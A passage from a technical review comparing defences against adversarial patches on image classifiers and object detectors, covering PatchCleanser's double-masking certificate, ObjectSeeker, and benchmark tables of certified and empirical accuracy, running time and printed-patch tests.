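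2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes the second round, return the majority answer from the first.

Suppose a classifier recognises the dog in a clean picture under every pair of masks, and someone then adds a patch to the picture. The patch can't make every first-round prediction "cat", because one mask covers the patch completely and the classifier still predicts "dog" with that mask in place.

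Now suppose most first-round answers are "cat". The mask that covers the patch is then in the minority. The patch stays covered whichever second mask is added, so all 36 answers are "dog" and the defence returns "dog". A minority mask that leaves part of the patch visible might give "fox", but one of the second masks will cover the patch and give "dog", so the answers disagree and the defence rejects "fox". So no patch within the size limit can change the result, whatever its pattern and even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

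The owner can check this condition on labelled test images by trying every pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that pass. These are the results on ImageNet with a vision transformer that is 84.8% accurate without the defence.

| Largest patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
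| 8% (64 by 64 pixels) | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 by 112 pixels) | above 80% | 20.5% |

Masking reduces clean accuracy far less than adversarial training does, because it leaves the classifier unchanged, but it takes more computation to classify each image. A clean image usually needs 36 model runs, each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds another 36, and the worst case is 1,296. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. With fewer, larger masks, they reduced this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a version that can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image, partly to reduce computation.

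The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender estimated. If the attacker halves the distance between camera and patch, a patch that covered 2% of the image covers 8%, and the guarantee from masks sized for 2% no longer holds. Overestimating the size is safer, since it barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

Relaxing the other assumptions lowers certified accuracy more. On 500 test images, it was 68.2% against one square patch covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangular patch of up to that area, and 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the best certified defence for single-label classifiers, and extends the method to multi-label classifiers.

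### From labels to boxes

ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to detectors. It divides the image in two with a horizontal or vertical line, runs the detector on each part, repeats this for many lines, and merges the boxes. If a line separates the patch from an object, the detector processes the object without the patch. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines, which requires at least 60 detector runs per image, and they report that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

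The guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's. It covers only attacks that hide objects, so a patch may still make the detector report an object that isn't there. If the patch is on the object, no line can separate the two, so the detector has to recognise the object from a part of it. The guarantee also applies only to objects that pass the check.

The certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard did worse than the best uncertified defences in a test with one patch per image from the T-SEA attack. The figures are again AP for people.

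| Defence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 43.7% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| PAD | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 86.1% |

The patches in this comparison were not designed to get past the defences, which favours PAD and NutNet. An adaptive attacker could make NutNet's result much lower, whereas no hiding attack within the limits ObjectSeeker's certificate assumes can take its result below a certified minimum. Zheng and colleagues measured AP under one attack and don't give that minimum, so the table can't show which defence is better in the worst case.

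### The three routes compared

The table shows one defence from each route. The figures for Jedi and PBCAT are Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people, and those for PatchCleanser are accuracy on ImageNet, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

| Defence | Assumption about the patch | Strongest test passed | Clean result, undefended and defended | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi (find and remove) | Higher entropy than its surroundings | Adaptive patch, 64.4% (undefended 37.3%) | 96.2% and 92.3% | 3.4 seconds per image |
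| PBCAT (train) | No fixed size or position, but similar enough to the training attacks | Adaptive clothing textures, 60.2% and 56.4% (undefended below 1%) | 96.2% and 95.4% | Same as the undefended detector |
| PatchCleanser (prove) | One patch, no larger than a known size | Every possible square patch of up to 2%, 62.1% | 84.8% and 83.9% | 36 or more model runs, 0.67 seconds |

For a camera that has to find people in real time, PBCAT has the strongest evidence, because it withstood the widest range of adaptive attacks and adds no computation after training. PatchCleanser suits classifying a few important images when a delay is acceptable. Owners can add Jedi to an existing model without retraining it.

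Only some of these defences have been tested on printed patterns. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches, took 540 pictures of them with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres, and used the pictures to test all nine defences that lack a proof of robustness. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many of the others because it often mistook people for patches and blacked them out. LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches in the published examples.

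Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing. The detector found the wearers in most frames, but the researchers give no detection rate. The results for PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard come from digital images. A certificate also covers a printed patch, as long as the patch stays within the size limit and the camera doesn't spread its effect to other pixels.

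Cameras also add noise, which most digital tests leave out. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted patches into photographs and then added noise. Scattered bright and dark pixels cut ResNet-50's accuracy on the patched photographs from 60.9% to 12.5%. Some of that drop comes from the noise itself, but the patches' success rate also rose, from 7.0% to 30.3%.

The printed tests were also easier than the digital ones in one respect, because the patterns were optimised against detectors but not against the defences. LGS, for example, removed printed patches designed without it in mind, but made detection worse when the attacker accounted for it.
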